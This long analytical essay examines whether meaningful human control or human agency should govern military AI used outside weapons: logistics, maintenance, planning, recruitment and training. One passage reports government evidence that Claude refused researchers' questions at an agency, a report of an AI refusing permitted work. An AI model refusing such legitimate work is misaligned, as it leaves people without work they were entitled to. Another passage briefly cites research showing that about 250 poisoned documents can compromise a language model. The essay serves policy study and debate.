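# Human control over military AI outside weapons: logistics, maintenance, mission planning, recruitment and training

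## Human control over weapons, and the military uses of AI that involve no weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and in much of the related work. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what control people must keep over such weapons. Their debate concerns the use of force, which here means selecting and attacking targets. Armed forces also use AI software to forecast demand for spare parts, predict engine failures, draft operational plans, score applicants and coach trainees. This software does not select or attack targets, though some of it influences where weapons later go. Whether principles for weapons should also govern it depends on what those principles require and what the software does.

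### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. (Its name comes from the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality.) The British government had assured Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 replied that the assurance meant little unless the government defined control, and it asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack. Approving a whole campaign would not meet that standard, because a general who does so has not decided on a later strike that a machine makes against something nobody foresaw.

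The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only. Suppose a red box appears around a vehicle on an operator's screen and a prompt gives her ten seconds to confirm the strike. She is a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a particular automated decision, but the term doesn't specify how well informed she is or how free she is to refuse. She may not know why the software marked the vehicle, or who is standing behind it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have raised doubt, makes her more likely to confirm the strike anyway.

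In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the conditions for an attack to count as a person's decision. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the result she wants, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. She also needs time to judge and a chance to intervene, and someone must be accountable for the outcome. In this sense, meaningful human control ("human control" for short) is the requirement that people understand enough, and have enough time and power to intervene, for an attack to be their decision.

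Much of what human control requires has to happen long before any attack. An operator can understand a weapon only if its engineers tested it in the conditions she faces, and can stop it only if they built in a way to do so. Discussions of human control therefore usually cover a system's whole life cycle, from the decision to build it through design, purchase, testing and use to retirement. No treaty in force contains the phrase "meaningful human control", and governments have never agreed on a definition.

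### The American wording

The United States has its own formula, which is older than Article 36's. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon first issued the directive on 21 November 2012, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that its purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Pentagon listed human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes. Any of these could also spoil a maintenance forecast, but in a weapon they could lead to an attack that nobody intended.

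"Judgment" is a different requirement from "control". In a paper for the international talks in 2018, the US delegation explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. The delegation added that people can exercise judgment without steering a weapon by hand, so long as they decide how, when, where and why to employ it. On that reading, a commander may exercise all the necessary judgment before launch. Article 36's demand applies to each attack, so it leaves less room for this.

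The Pentagon revised the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, agreed that little had changed and called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The directive mainly sets procedures. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, and the 2023 revision created a working group to support those reviews. The directive does not cover cyber systems, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted, or unarmed platforms.

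On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, a category much wider than weapons. The deadline passed in early September, but by the end of that month the Pentagon had not published a new directive, so the January 2023 text was still the latest public version.

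Part of the argument over the update is about what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. A writer in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, thinks the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul. If the CSIS proposal were adopted, some programs that now count as analysis would come under the weapons rules.

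### The guiding principles of 2019

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts does the detailed work. In November 2019 the convention's member states adopted eleven guiding principles from that group. They are not binding. In brief:

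- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones.
- (b) People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This holds across the whole life cycle.
- (c) The interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics.
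- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it.
- (f) States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorists.
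- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in the design, development, testing and deployment of new technology in any weapon system.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with international humanitarian law and other legal obligations.
- (i) Policymakers should not attribute human qualities to these technologies.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies.
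- (k) The convention offers an appropriate framework for the issue, one that seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Several of these principles invoke international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions before attacking.

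The principles do not mention meaningful human control. Principle (c) comes closest, but it treats human involvement as a means of ensuring lawful use, and the extent of that involvement varies from case to case. The principles cover "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", so a program that ranks requests for fuel falls outside them. Principle (j), on peaceful uses, does not obviously cover such a program either, because supplying an army with fuel in wartime is hard to describe as a peaceful use. The member states did not address this kind of military software in 2019.

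### Where the weapons talks stand

The convention's members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. At a week-long session that ended in early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave up some of the text's substance to reach agreement. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a fuller account in Romanian, reports two more deletions, a requirement that the systems function predictably and reliably and a provision on ethical considerations. The two delegations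 pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, with the UN's cameras off and civil society out of the room.

These details of a closed meeting come from one newspaper's reporting, and the State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN gave it no further comment. If they are accurate, the cuts removed the check on targets as well as predictability and reliability, which come first among the conditions that Roff and Moyes set for human control. The American role is somewhat ironic because, as Adevărul points out, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to those removed.

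The convention's Seventh Review Conference followed, ending early on 21 November. It gave the group of experts two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, said that around 100 nations supported the move and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

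Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted that the path to a binding instrument remained open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The same article reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had called for the negotiation of an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before. Neither disputes that the legal form is undecided. Anyone applying the weapons principles to other software would therefore be relying on a text that governments are still disputing. The new mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons only, so rules for supply or recruitment software would need another forum.

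### Eighteen tasks before the attack

Discussion of military AI outside weapons has grown alongside these talks. At a summit on responsible military AI in early 2023, participating states issued a call to action that acknowledged a growing range of uses. The most detailed account of those uses is *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN. It identifies 18 "upstream" tasks in four areas. These are military tasks that come before target selection and attack, such as supply, planning or training.

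| Area | Tasks | Examples of what AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control (8 tasks) | Analyse targets; choose weapons; assess their effects; estimate civilian harm; draft the mission plan; plan for contingencies; adapt manoeuvres; assess the campaign's impact | Propose several plans for a mission; simulate where forces should stand |
| Information management (7 tasks) | Clean and combine surveillance data; analyse them; compare own, friendly and enemy capabilities; study the environment; summarise; distribute; keep information secure | Summarise reports; build maps of conflict areas in real time; detect intruders in a network |
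| Logistics (2 tasks) | Support a deployment with equipment, transport and personnel; monitor the condition of people and equipment | Recommend routes; predict resupply needs; warn of a part that needs servicing |
| Training (1 task) | Train personnel and run simulations | Supply opponents matched to a trainee's level; tailor lessons to progress |

Grand-Clément built the map from published literature, interviews and an expert workshop, and looked ahead to about 2035. The map shows what experts judged technically feasible, and she warns that a feasible capability may never enter service. Some of it is already dated. In 2023 the experts could not agree whether AI could already write reports and extract key points from data or would only be able to in the near future. Most of that disagreement has ended now that commercial language models can do both.

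Some "upstream" tasks are closely tied to the use of force. Eight of the 18 tasks belong to command and control. The first of these is identifying the most relevant targets, and others concern choosing a weapon and estimating how many civilians an attack would harm. Grand-Clément excludes selecting and engaging a target, but an officer who selects from a list ranked by software is using the results of an upstream task. She also notes that faster upstream analysis can speed up decisions about targets. Because this map puts ordering tyres in the same category as estimating civilian harm, a rule that suits one task in the category may make no sense for another.

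She asks which tasks have stronger ethical or legal reasons for requiring human control, and for which it would merely make the software less useful, but she does not answer. Overall, she judges that discussions of meaningful human control "may be just as relevant to upstream tasks as to downstream ones", partly because her experts named much the same problems in every area, including poor data, systems whose results cannot be explained, overreliance and fading skills. This is informed opinion about risks, and it does not establish how often the problems occur or how much harm they do. She also suggests that decision makers may find AI less controversial upstream partly because it is less visible there.

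### Five kinds of software

The examples below all come from the United States, which publishes more about its programs than most countries do.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel, food, medicine and spare parts for the US armed forces, uses machine learning to forecast demand. The software uses past orders, stock levels and rates of use to estimate how many units of an item the forces will need. The agency's supply planners use that estimate to decide what to buy and how much to hold. A wrong estimate can tie up money in excess stock or leave an aircraft waiting for a part.

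Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when data suggest that a part will soon fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. The US Air Force does this with PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which the company C3 AI built. The program uses sensor readings and maintenance records to flag components at risk of failing. Maintenance staff then decide whether to inspect the component, replace it or leave it in the aircraft.

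**Planning.** A military staff normally prepares several alternative plans, called courses of action, for a commander to choose from. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a planning system meant first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is designed to take operational information from planners, draft courses of action and test them in simulations. The staff then revises them and the commander chooses. Of the five examples, this one is closest to the use of force, because a plan may already determine where the fighting takes place and against whom.

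Applicants to the US Army take a computer test called the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System. They choose which of two statements describes them better, and the test selects the next pair based on their earlier answers. Their choices are used to calculate scores on traits such as dependability, and personnel officials have used these scores to screen some groups of applicants. The test relies on an older statistical method and is far simpler than a language model, but applicants scored by either are in much the same position, because a number they cannot easily check affects whether they get the job.

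UNIDIR's four areas do not include recruitment. Grand-Clément left out the daily running of the armed forces, including human resource management and payroll, because her study was about military operations. This exclusion does not imply a view on whether software used for such work needs human control.

**Training.** US Army researchers developed the Generalized Intelligent Framework for Tutoring, a set of tools for building automated tutors. These tutors compare a trainee's answers and actions in an exercise with a model of what she should know, then return feedback, a hint or a harder task. The trainee acts on this response directly. An instructor may review her progress later without having approved any step.

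The supply, maintenance and planning programs are decision-support systems, which give a person analysis, predictions or recommendations and leave the formal decision to that person. The label fits the training and recruitment programs less well, because an automated tutor chooses the next exercise itself, and a personality test with a fixed cut-off score can in effect decide an application even if an official signs the letter. In every case, if the planner, mechanic or recruiter cannot tell a good output from a bad one, making the formal decision may give them as little control as the button gives the operator who has ten seconds to decide.

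### Three positions

Do the principles that governments and campaigners developed for weapons apply to military uses of AI that involve no weapon? If so, what would people have to understand, decide and be able to change in each use? One position is that human control should be required only for the use of force, and that ordinary management and quality standards suffice for everything else. Another is that every military use of AI should preserve human agency, meaning people's capacity to foresee what a system will do, decide in time and change how it is used. A third is that human involvement should increase with the harm an error could do, whether or not the software is part of a weapon.

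## The view that human control should be required only for the use of force

Governments already treat the use of force as a special case, since the 2019 guiding principles and Directive 3000.09 apply only to weapon systems. Few people have explicitly argued that human control should be required only for the use of force, and the best argument for this view relies on writers who accept only part of it.

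### Why targeting may be a special case

*The End of the Loop* (2026), by Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, comes closest to a published defence of this view. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop" and instead require meaningful human control over AI in targeting. He considers control meaningful if a person can still understand and shape what a system produces. He takes no position on requiring it elsewhere. In a footnote he sets aside logistics, training and administration, which he says look "less problematic" on their face and are not "high impact" uses under a 2024 US framework.

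He gives two reasons for concentrating on targeting. The first is that targeting is the only area where the military uses AI differently from everyone else. A Pentagon personnel or finance office, for example, may use the software much as the Treasury does. The second is that he thinks rules for targeting can serve as an upper bound for rules on military AI in general, because lethal uses require the greatest restraint.

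The idea that targeting sets an upper bound on the need for human control gives this position limited support, because other uses may still need some control even if they need no more than targeting does. DiNapoli's definition of control also does not mention weapons. Under that definition, a supply planner who cannot understand or shape a forecast lacks control of it, though DiNapoli leaves open whether she should have it.

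DiNapoli also applies his standard to more than the weapon itself. At Project Convergence, a 2020 demonstration, the US military tested three linked programs. TITAN combined data from various sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated their coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover these programs because none of them is a weapon system, and DiNapoli regards this as a gap that his standard should fill. The more defensible version of the view therefore treats software that finds and nominates targets as part of the use of force. Someone must still decide where finding targets ends and ordinary planning begins, which depends on what each planning program does.

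### The law of attack and the decision to kill

The legal argument rests on international humanitarian law, whose rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks and call for human deliberation. DiNapoli quotes Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who holds that the law presupposes human combatants and obliges them to consider the loss of life. Ordering tyres or grading a trainee involves no such judgment, so the law's reason for human control does not apply to those tasks.

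The premises are sound, but the conclusion follows only if people make the judgment at the time of the attack. If a plan from weeks earlier has already fixed which district the troops will fight through, much of the weighing of civilian deaths is over before anybody picks a target. Whether this happens depends on the planning software and on how thoroughly the staff rework its drafts. The legal argument works well for engine forecasts and first-aid lessons.

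DiNapoli's objection is moral and does not depend on machines breaking the law. He argues that people on one side of a war have to recognise the humanity of people on the other, and that distance makes this harder. He can imagine a machine that applies the rules on distinction and proportionality better than people do, because it never gets tired or bored. In his example, an armed drone follows enemy fighters through a city and fires when the crowd thins out, killing civilians. Those deaths may well be lawful, but a person might have waited one more block, where there were no civilians to kill. People who would require human control only for the use of force can adopt this argument almost unchanged, because a program that forecasts demand for brake pads does not decide whether anyone lives or dies.

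However, people can die without anyone having decided to kill them. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured another 48. DiNapoli recounts that steering control had passed by accident from one station to another, and the confused crew did not sort it out in time. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the case to show that blame tends to fall on operators while designers escape it, and he does not present the steering system as AI. The case still supports the reply, because people died when a crew could not understand and correct a system in time, although nobody had fired a weapon.

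A defender of this view can answer that the Navy needed a better steering system and better training, and that neither requires a principle about machines and killing. The moral objection to machines killing people does not apply to the *McCain* collision, but it may not be the only reason for wanting human control. How much the other reasons matter depends on the use. They matter more for forecasts about ejection seats, where an error can kill a pilot, than for forecasts about office chairs.

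### Unlike systems

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another, which is a reason to distrust any single rule for all of them. They go through the software type by type, from programs that recommend targets to programs that draft emails. Facial recognition software can produce false matches, for example, while software that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech has other faults, such as flagging a harmless local expression as suspect. They conclude that critics and regulators should name the system they mean, because rules for "AI" in general could be unworkable.

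This partly supports the position. Objections to autonomous weapons do not automatically apply to a program that schedules repairs, and anyone who wants to extend them to such a program has to show that they apply. Wood and colleagues also expect few ethical or legal problems from automated aerial refuelling. They see the main question as whether the system works, although they would want safeguards for civilian aircraft and people on the ground.

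They do not argue that human control belongs only to force, and parts of their survey count against it. Their verdicts vary widely among programs that never leave the office. GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's own policy documents, raises few concerns in their view. They call it "highly risky" to use large language models even for mundane office work, partly because an adversary could plant corrupted data on the public internet, from which the models learn. They cite research in which as few as 250 pieces of such data were enough to compromise a system. (Some of their case against language models is sweeping. They describe every output as a fabrication that may happen to be true, which is a contested way to put it.)

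On the other hand, they see fewer problems with some weapons than with decision-support systems. If a missile only completes an attack within limits that people have already set, the concerns are mostly about its reliability, its predictability and mistakes in targeting. Whether a system is a weapon is therefore a poor guide to how many problems it raises, though it may be a better guide to how serious they are. Wood and colleagues note that a program for analysing intelligence and a program for recommending targets can make the same mistake, and that only the significance of the output differs. This supports paying special attention to targeting, but only because of the size of the harm, and other software can also cause serious harm.

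### Whether the principle would lose its force

Another worry is that "human control" will stop meaning much if it covers everything. A demand on governments is useful only if they cannot meet it with a token effort. Officials who had to exercise meaningful human control over thousands of spare-parts forecasts would simply click "approve" on each one. Once that counted as human control, a government could offer the same click as control over an air strike. On this argument, it would be safer to reserve the phrase for decisions where a click is plainly not enough.

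There is little direct evidence for this. Wood, the survey's lead author, notes in a solo paper (2026) that the phrase has already spread from weapons to medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general. He also complains that the works most ardently demanding such control often failed to specify what it would look like in practice. But he finds the same vagueness in Article 36's first papers, so the phrase's later spread cannot have caused it. He thinks later writers have refined the idea considerably, and he expects his own arguments about control to apply to other fields with some changes.

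The phrase has nonetheless lost support in the weapons talks. The group of experts in Geneva now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably, Wood suggests, because some states had come to find the older wording too political. That disagreement was among diplomats about weapons and did not concern AI used for logistics or maintenance.

DiNapoli regards the looseness of the standard as a strength. He compares it with the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a general test that courts adapt to circumstances. They expect different things of drivers and surgeons, and the test has survived. The remaining worry is that staff who approve routine forecasts all day will come to approve lists of targets just as routinely. Researchers could test this prediction, and the results might well differ between a depot, where nobody ever sees a list of targets, and a headquarters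 where the same officers handle both forecasts and target lists.

### What ordinary management already covers

Armies ran depots and personnel offices long before they had software, and they have ways of catching mistakes there, including acceptance tests, inspections, audits and complaints procedures. Unlike a missile strike on a bus, errors in a depot can usually be reversed, for example by reordering a missing part. If armies can already catch and reverse these mistakes, a separate principle of human control would add paperwork but little safety. DiNapoli's comparison with the Treasury supports the same conclusion. Civil servants manage payroll software without any doctrine of meaningful human control, and it is not obvious why an army's payroll should need one.

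This argument depends more than the others for the view on facts about particular uses, because its premises may be true of one program and false of another. Ordinary checks work when someone notices that an output is wrong, has time to object and is listened to. A mechanic looking at an engine can more easily notice an error than a recruiter reading a score. An applicant whom a test wrongly screens out may never learn of the mistake.

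The comparison with the Treasury is also weaker in wartime. As Wood and colleagues point out, an enemy is likely to change circumstances in ways nobody foresaw, and a maintenance program trained only on past data will perform poorly until someone retrains it. Reordering a part is much harder once the enemy has cut the supply route.

### The argument from speed

Some officials worry less about these distinctions than about adopting AI too slowly. They think every extra check on staff work gives an advantage to a rival. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically used AI too little and now needs to integrate it rapidly across the workforce, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

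The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has turned this outlook into orders. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy sets up seven projects, and three of them bear directly on staff work:

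- GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models, at all classification levels.
- Enterprise Agents will work out how to build and deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own, for the department's office work.
- Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

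Hegseth also listed "blockers" he wants removed, including obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring, the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, and test and evaluation. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

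The strategy does not distinguish between office work and attacks, although someone who wanted human control only for force would expect it to loosen checks on the first and keep them for the second. The unclassified text never mentions human control or human judgment, and Agent Network covers both planning and attacks. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so on its face the board's power could extend to the weapons rules as well. Hegseth did not repeal the directive, and the classified annexes may contain more. Still, the public text supports the view's demand for fewer checks on staff work but not its demand for strict checks on force.

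The strategy also requires "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would not accept. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He also listed operational planning, simulation and intelligence analysis among the work Claude already did for the military. The department said it had no interest in either excluded use but wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The department barred the company's products in March, and courts have since split over whether it could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic did not exclude other military work, but the government produced evidence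 of problems there too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises that evidence, which was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation.

DiNapoli argues that the reasoning for giving up human control to stay ahead of rivals could be used to dispose of any restraint in war. He gives the ban on chemical weapons as an example of a rule that is burdensome to obey. He is writing about targeting, where restraint protects civilians. The case for speed is stronger for office software, since having a person check every routine memo might not be worth the effort. That depends on the task, particularly on how often the software is wrong, how long a check takes and what an uncaught error would do.

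The argument from speed undercuts the argument from ordinary management, because ordinary management includes testing and certification. Nobody can consistently hold that depots need no special principle because the department tests its software, and also welcome a strategy that lists testing as a blocker. DiNapoli describes three ways people can control a system: designing and testing it, taking part in its operation, or supervising it. He argues that less human involvement in one requires more in another. If the board waived the tests for a supply program, planners would have to check its forecasts more closely, which could use up the time the department had saved by fielding it early. The seriousness of this problem depends on which tests the board waives and for which programs.

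## The view that human agency should be kept in every military use of AI

When Article 36 called for human control, it had in mind a person deciding on a particular attack. A supply planner doesn't decide on attacks. She works through forecasts all week, changing some and leaving others alone, often with no single moment of decision, so it is slightly awkward to ask whether she "controls" the software. Some scholars prefer to ask about her human agency, meaning what she can foresee, decide and change. They ask the same about the people who designed, bought and tested the program, and they want armed forces to preserve human agency wherever they use AI.

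### From control to agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, traces the problem to the start of the debate in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). She writes that "control" at first concerned mainly the last stage of targeting, when a weapon uses force. Regulators came to rely on a person "in the loop" at that stage, or "on the loop", supervising with a limited time to veto. Bode objects that this person may have no real effect. Having someone at that stage doesn't fix data that was badly prepared years earlier, and the rule doesn't account for how working with a machine affects the person's judgment. Bode acknowledges that later writers extended "control" to the whole life cycle, but she still prefers "agency" because "control" suggests one person directing a machine from above.

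Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, takes her evidence from air defence, loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then crash into a target) and decision-support systems used in targeting. Air defence, which 89 states operate according to an estimate she cites, is among the oldest examples. Designers began automating it in the 1960s because they thought people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. Bode writes that this left operators with little to do for long periods and then only a few seconds to make a decision, using a system whose workings they could not easily follow. She lists these difficulties among the factors in air defence failures, based on an analysis that drew on the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. She concludes that armed forces have come to accept a reduced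 human role through daily practice, without announcing it as policy.

Those five cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often a person in the loop is powerless. They also all involve weapons, so they cannot establish that something similar happens in a supply office. It could, since people who approve forecasts without reading them may come to see that as their job.

*From Human Control to Human Agency in the Debate about Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint by Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Alexander Blanchard, is about the change of term. Nadibaidze and Bode then developed practical advice from the idea.

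### One supply recommendation

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a toolkit of recommended practices published in January 2026, gives the most precise definition of agency. It defines human agency as the capacity to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in a ...", to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

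Suppose a program recommends moving 30 hydraulic pumps for helicopters from a northern depot to a southern one, because it predicts more flying in the south. The planner can foresee the effects without understanding the statistics, but she needs to know that the prediction is based on past flying hours and that the program has no data on next week's exercise in the north. She should also be able to work out what would happen if the recommendation were a mistake. Perhaps the northern helicopters would have no spare pump for three weeks.

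A supply officer needs time to decide whether to follow the software's recommendation, and enough standing in the organisation to disagree with it. She can ring the squadron concerned if she has one recommendation to review before a truck leaves on Thursday, but probably not if she has 400 to clear before lunch. She is not free to disagree if her superiors treat every departure from the software as a failing.

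Finally, her decision has to make a difference, whether she refuses the transfer, sends ten pumps or waits until after the exercise. But the definition refers to the use of the system, which covers more than a single shipment. If the program keeps overlooking exercises, she needs some way to get its engineers to correct it, or to persuade her commander to stop relying on it for helicopter parts. If she can turn down a shipment but gets no answer to her fault reports, she has only part of what the definition requires.

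Because agency is a capacity, the planner does not have to use it on every pump. This partly answers the worry that human control over thousands of forecasts would turn into thousands of empty clicks. She can let most recommendations through, provided she could examine any of them and has a good idea which ones deserve it. (Whether people keep a skill they rarely use is a separate question, and an important one for training.)

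### Nine stages and 49 participants

The planner cannot foresee much if nobody recorded what the program leaves out. The AutoPractices Project therefore spreads its advice over a life cycle of nine stages, which it takes from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, a body that writes technical standards. For the pump program, the stages would look roughly like this:

1. Before development, officials set the program's purpose and limits, for example peacetime demand only.
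2. In research and development, engineers document gaps in the data and design a screen that shows when a forecast is unreliable.
3. At procurement, buyers check that the product works as intended and ask planners how much power to intervene they need.
4. In testing, evaluation, verification and validation, independent auditors try the program in varied scenarios without taking the vendor's word for its accuracy.
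5. To prepare the people involved, instructors teach planners to cross-check outputs and explain how people come to trust software too much.
6. At the political and strategic level, leaders learn what the program can and cannot do.
7. At the operational level, commanders keep the program to the circumstances its designers anticipated.
8. In everyday tactical use, planners watch for faults and report them to the testers.
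9. At review, officials decide whether to keep, update, pause or retire the program.

The stages can overlap or recur. The definition seemed to some project participants to be about the moment of use, but most of their suggestions concerned the early stages.

The 49 participants came from technical, military, legal and political fields and from every region of the world, and all took part in a personal capacity. They answered a survey, gave interviews or attended workshops, and they commented on a map of practices and on a draft. The resulting toolkit is a good guide to what experienced people consider sensible but a weaker guide to what works, because a consultation cannot measure whether planners catch more bad forecasts after following the advice. The project also assumed from the start that people should keep their agency throughout the life cycle, so the toolkit explains how to preserve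 agency but is not evidence that every use needs it.

The AutoPractices Project says that defence organisations already apply many of these practices to other systems, and part of its purpose is to insist that they still apply to AI. Someone who trusts ordinary management to catch mistakes in a depot could accept most of them, but would disagree with supporters of the agency view when a department wanted to skip a test to save time. On the agency view, the planner loses something she needs whenever nobody has checked the program under the conditions she works in.

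The toolkit is still mainly about the use of force. The AutoPractices Project describes it as particularly relevant to decisions on the use of force, and the toolkit defines decision-support systems as tools for tasks in military targeting. Its practices include classifying a system's role in the use of force and logging the targeting process. But the project does not tie the toolkit to a specific set of systems, and one participant hoped for a framework that many different people could put into practice. Applying it to the maintenance of hydraulic pumps is reasonable, but most of the participants' advice was about decisions much closer to an attack.

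### People and software that influence each other

The planner also affects the program. Suppose she accepts a forecast that is too low and the depot runs out of pumps. Squadrons that cannot get one may stop ordering and take parts from grounded aircraft. Because the program learns from past orders, it then treats the drop in orders as a drop in demand and lowers its next forecast. The planner may have exercised control at every step by approving each order, but her decisions and the program's forecasts influenced each other and together caused a shortage.

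The concept of control is poorly suited to military AI outside weapons. In January 2023, six researchers in law, ethics and computer science accepted in the DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* that meaningful human control had been helpful at first, but argued that it fails to address how people and AI systems depend on and change each other. They proposed human agency as the better tool. They also wanted international rules to cover a wide range of military AI beyond weapons, including the combined effects of several systems working together. However, their main examples were intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and their few pages of recommendations gave little detail on what human agency would require anyone to do.

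Bode explains this mutual influence with a theory she calls distributed agency. She draws on actor-network theory, a school of social research that treats anything taking part in a process as an actor, whether or not it is human. In her theory, agency arises from how the planner and the program work together, rather than belonging to either one. The balance between people and machines lies on a spectrum and varies from one arrangement to another. The program can share in agency without wanting anything, and its share is partly human because people chose its design and labelled its data.

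Software can describe the stock on hand, predict demand or recommend a transfer. The planner need not lose more of the decision as the software moves from describing to recommending. Someone who questions every recommendation may keep more of the decision than someone who assumes a stock count is complete and never thinks of the parts it misses. On Bode's account, human agency depends on how people work with the software day to day, which an outsider could learn only by watching them.

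This conflicts with how armed forces often divide up work. A 2018 concept note from the British Ministry of Defence proposed giving machines and people the tasks each does best. Bode notes that engineers have long criticized this approach because handing a task to a machine can create new weaknesses, notably since people are bad at staying alert while they supervise. The DILEMA researchers similarly advise against comparing people with machines, and would instead judge how the two together affect decisions. For the pump program, forecast accuracy alone is therefore a poor test. Testing should also cover whether planners notice when the program is wrong and whether they order better than they did without it.

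### Early tasks that shape later ones

In UNIDIR's study of AI beyond weapons, Grand-Clément gives another reason to look beyond the use of force, arguing that upstream tasks shape the tasks that follow. If software overestimates the fuel needed to reach a town by the northern road, the staff may drop that road from every course of action, leaving the commander to choose among plans that all go south. An officer reviewing the final plan has little reason to question the fuel estimate, which by then looks like a fact about the terrain. Upstream uses also attract less scrutiny, Grand-Clément suggests, so mistakes may enter a plan where the fewest people are looking for them.

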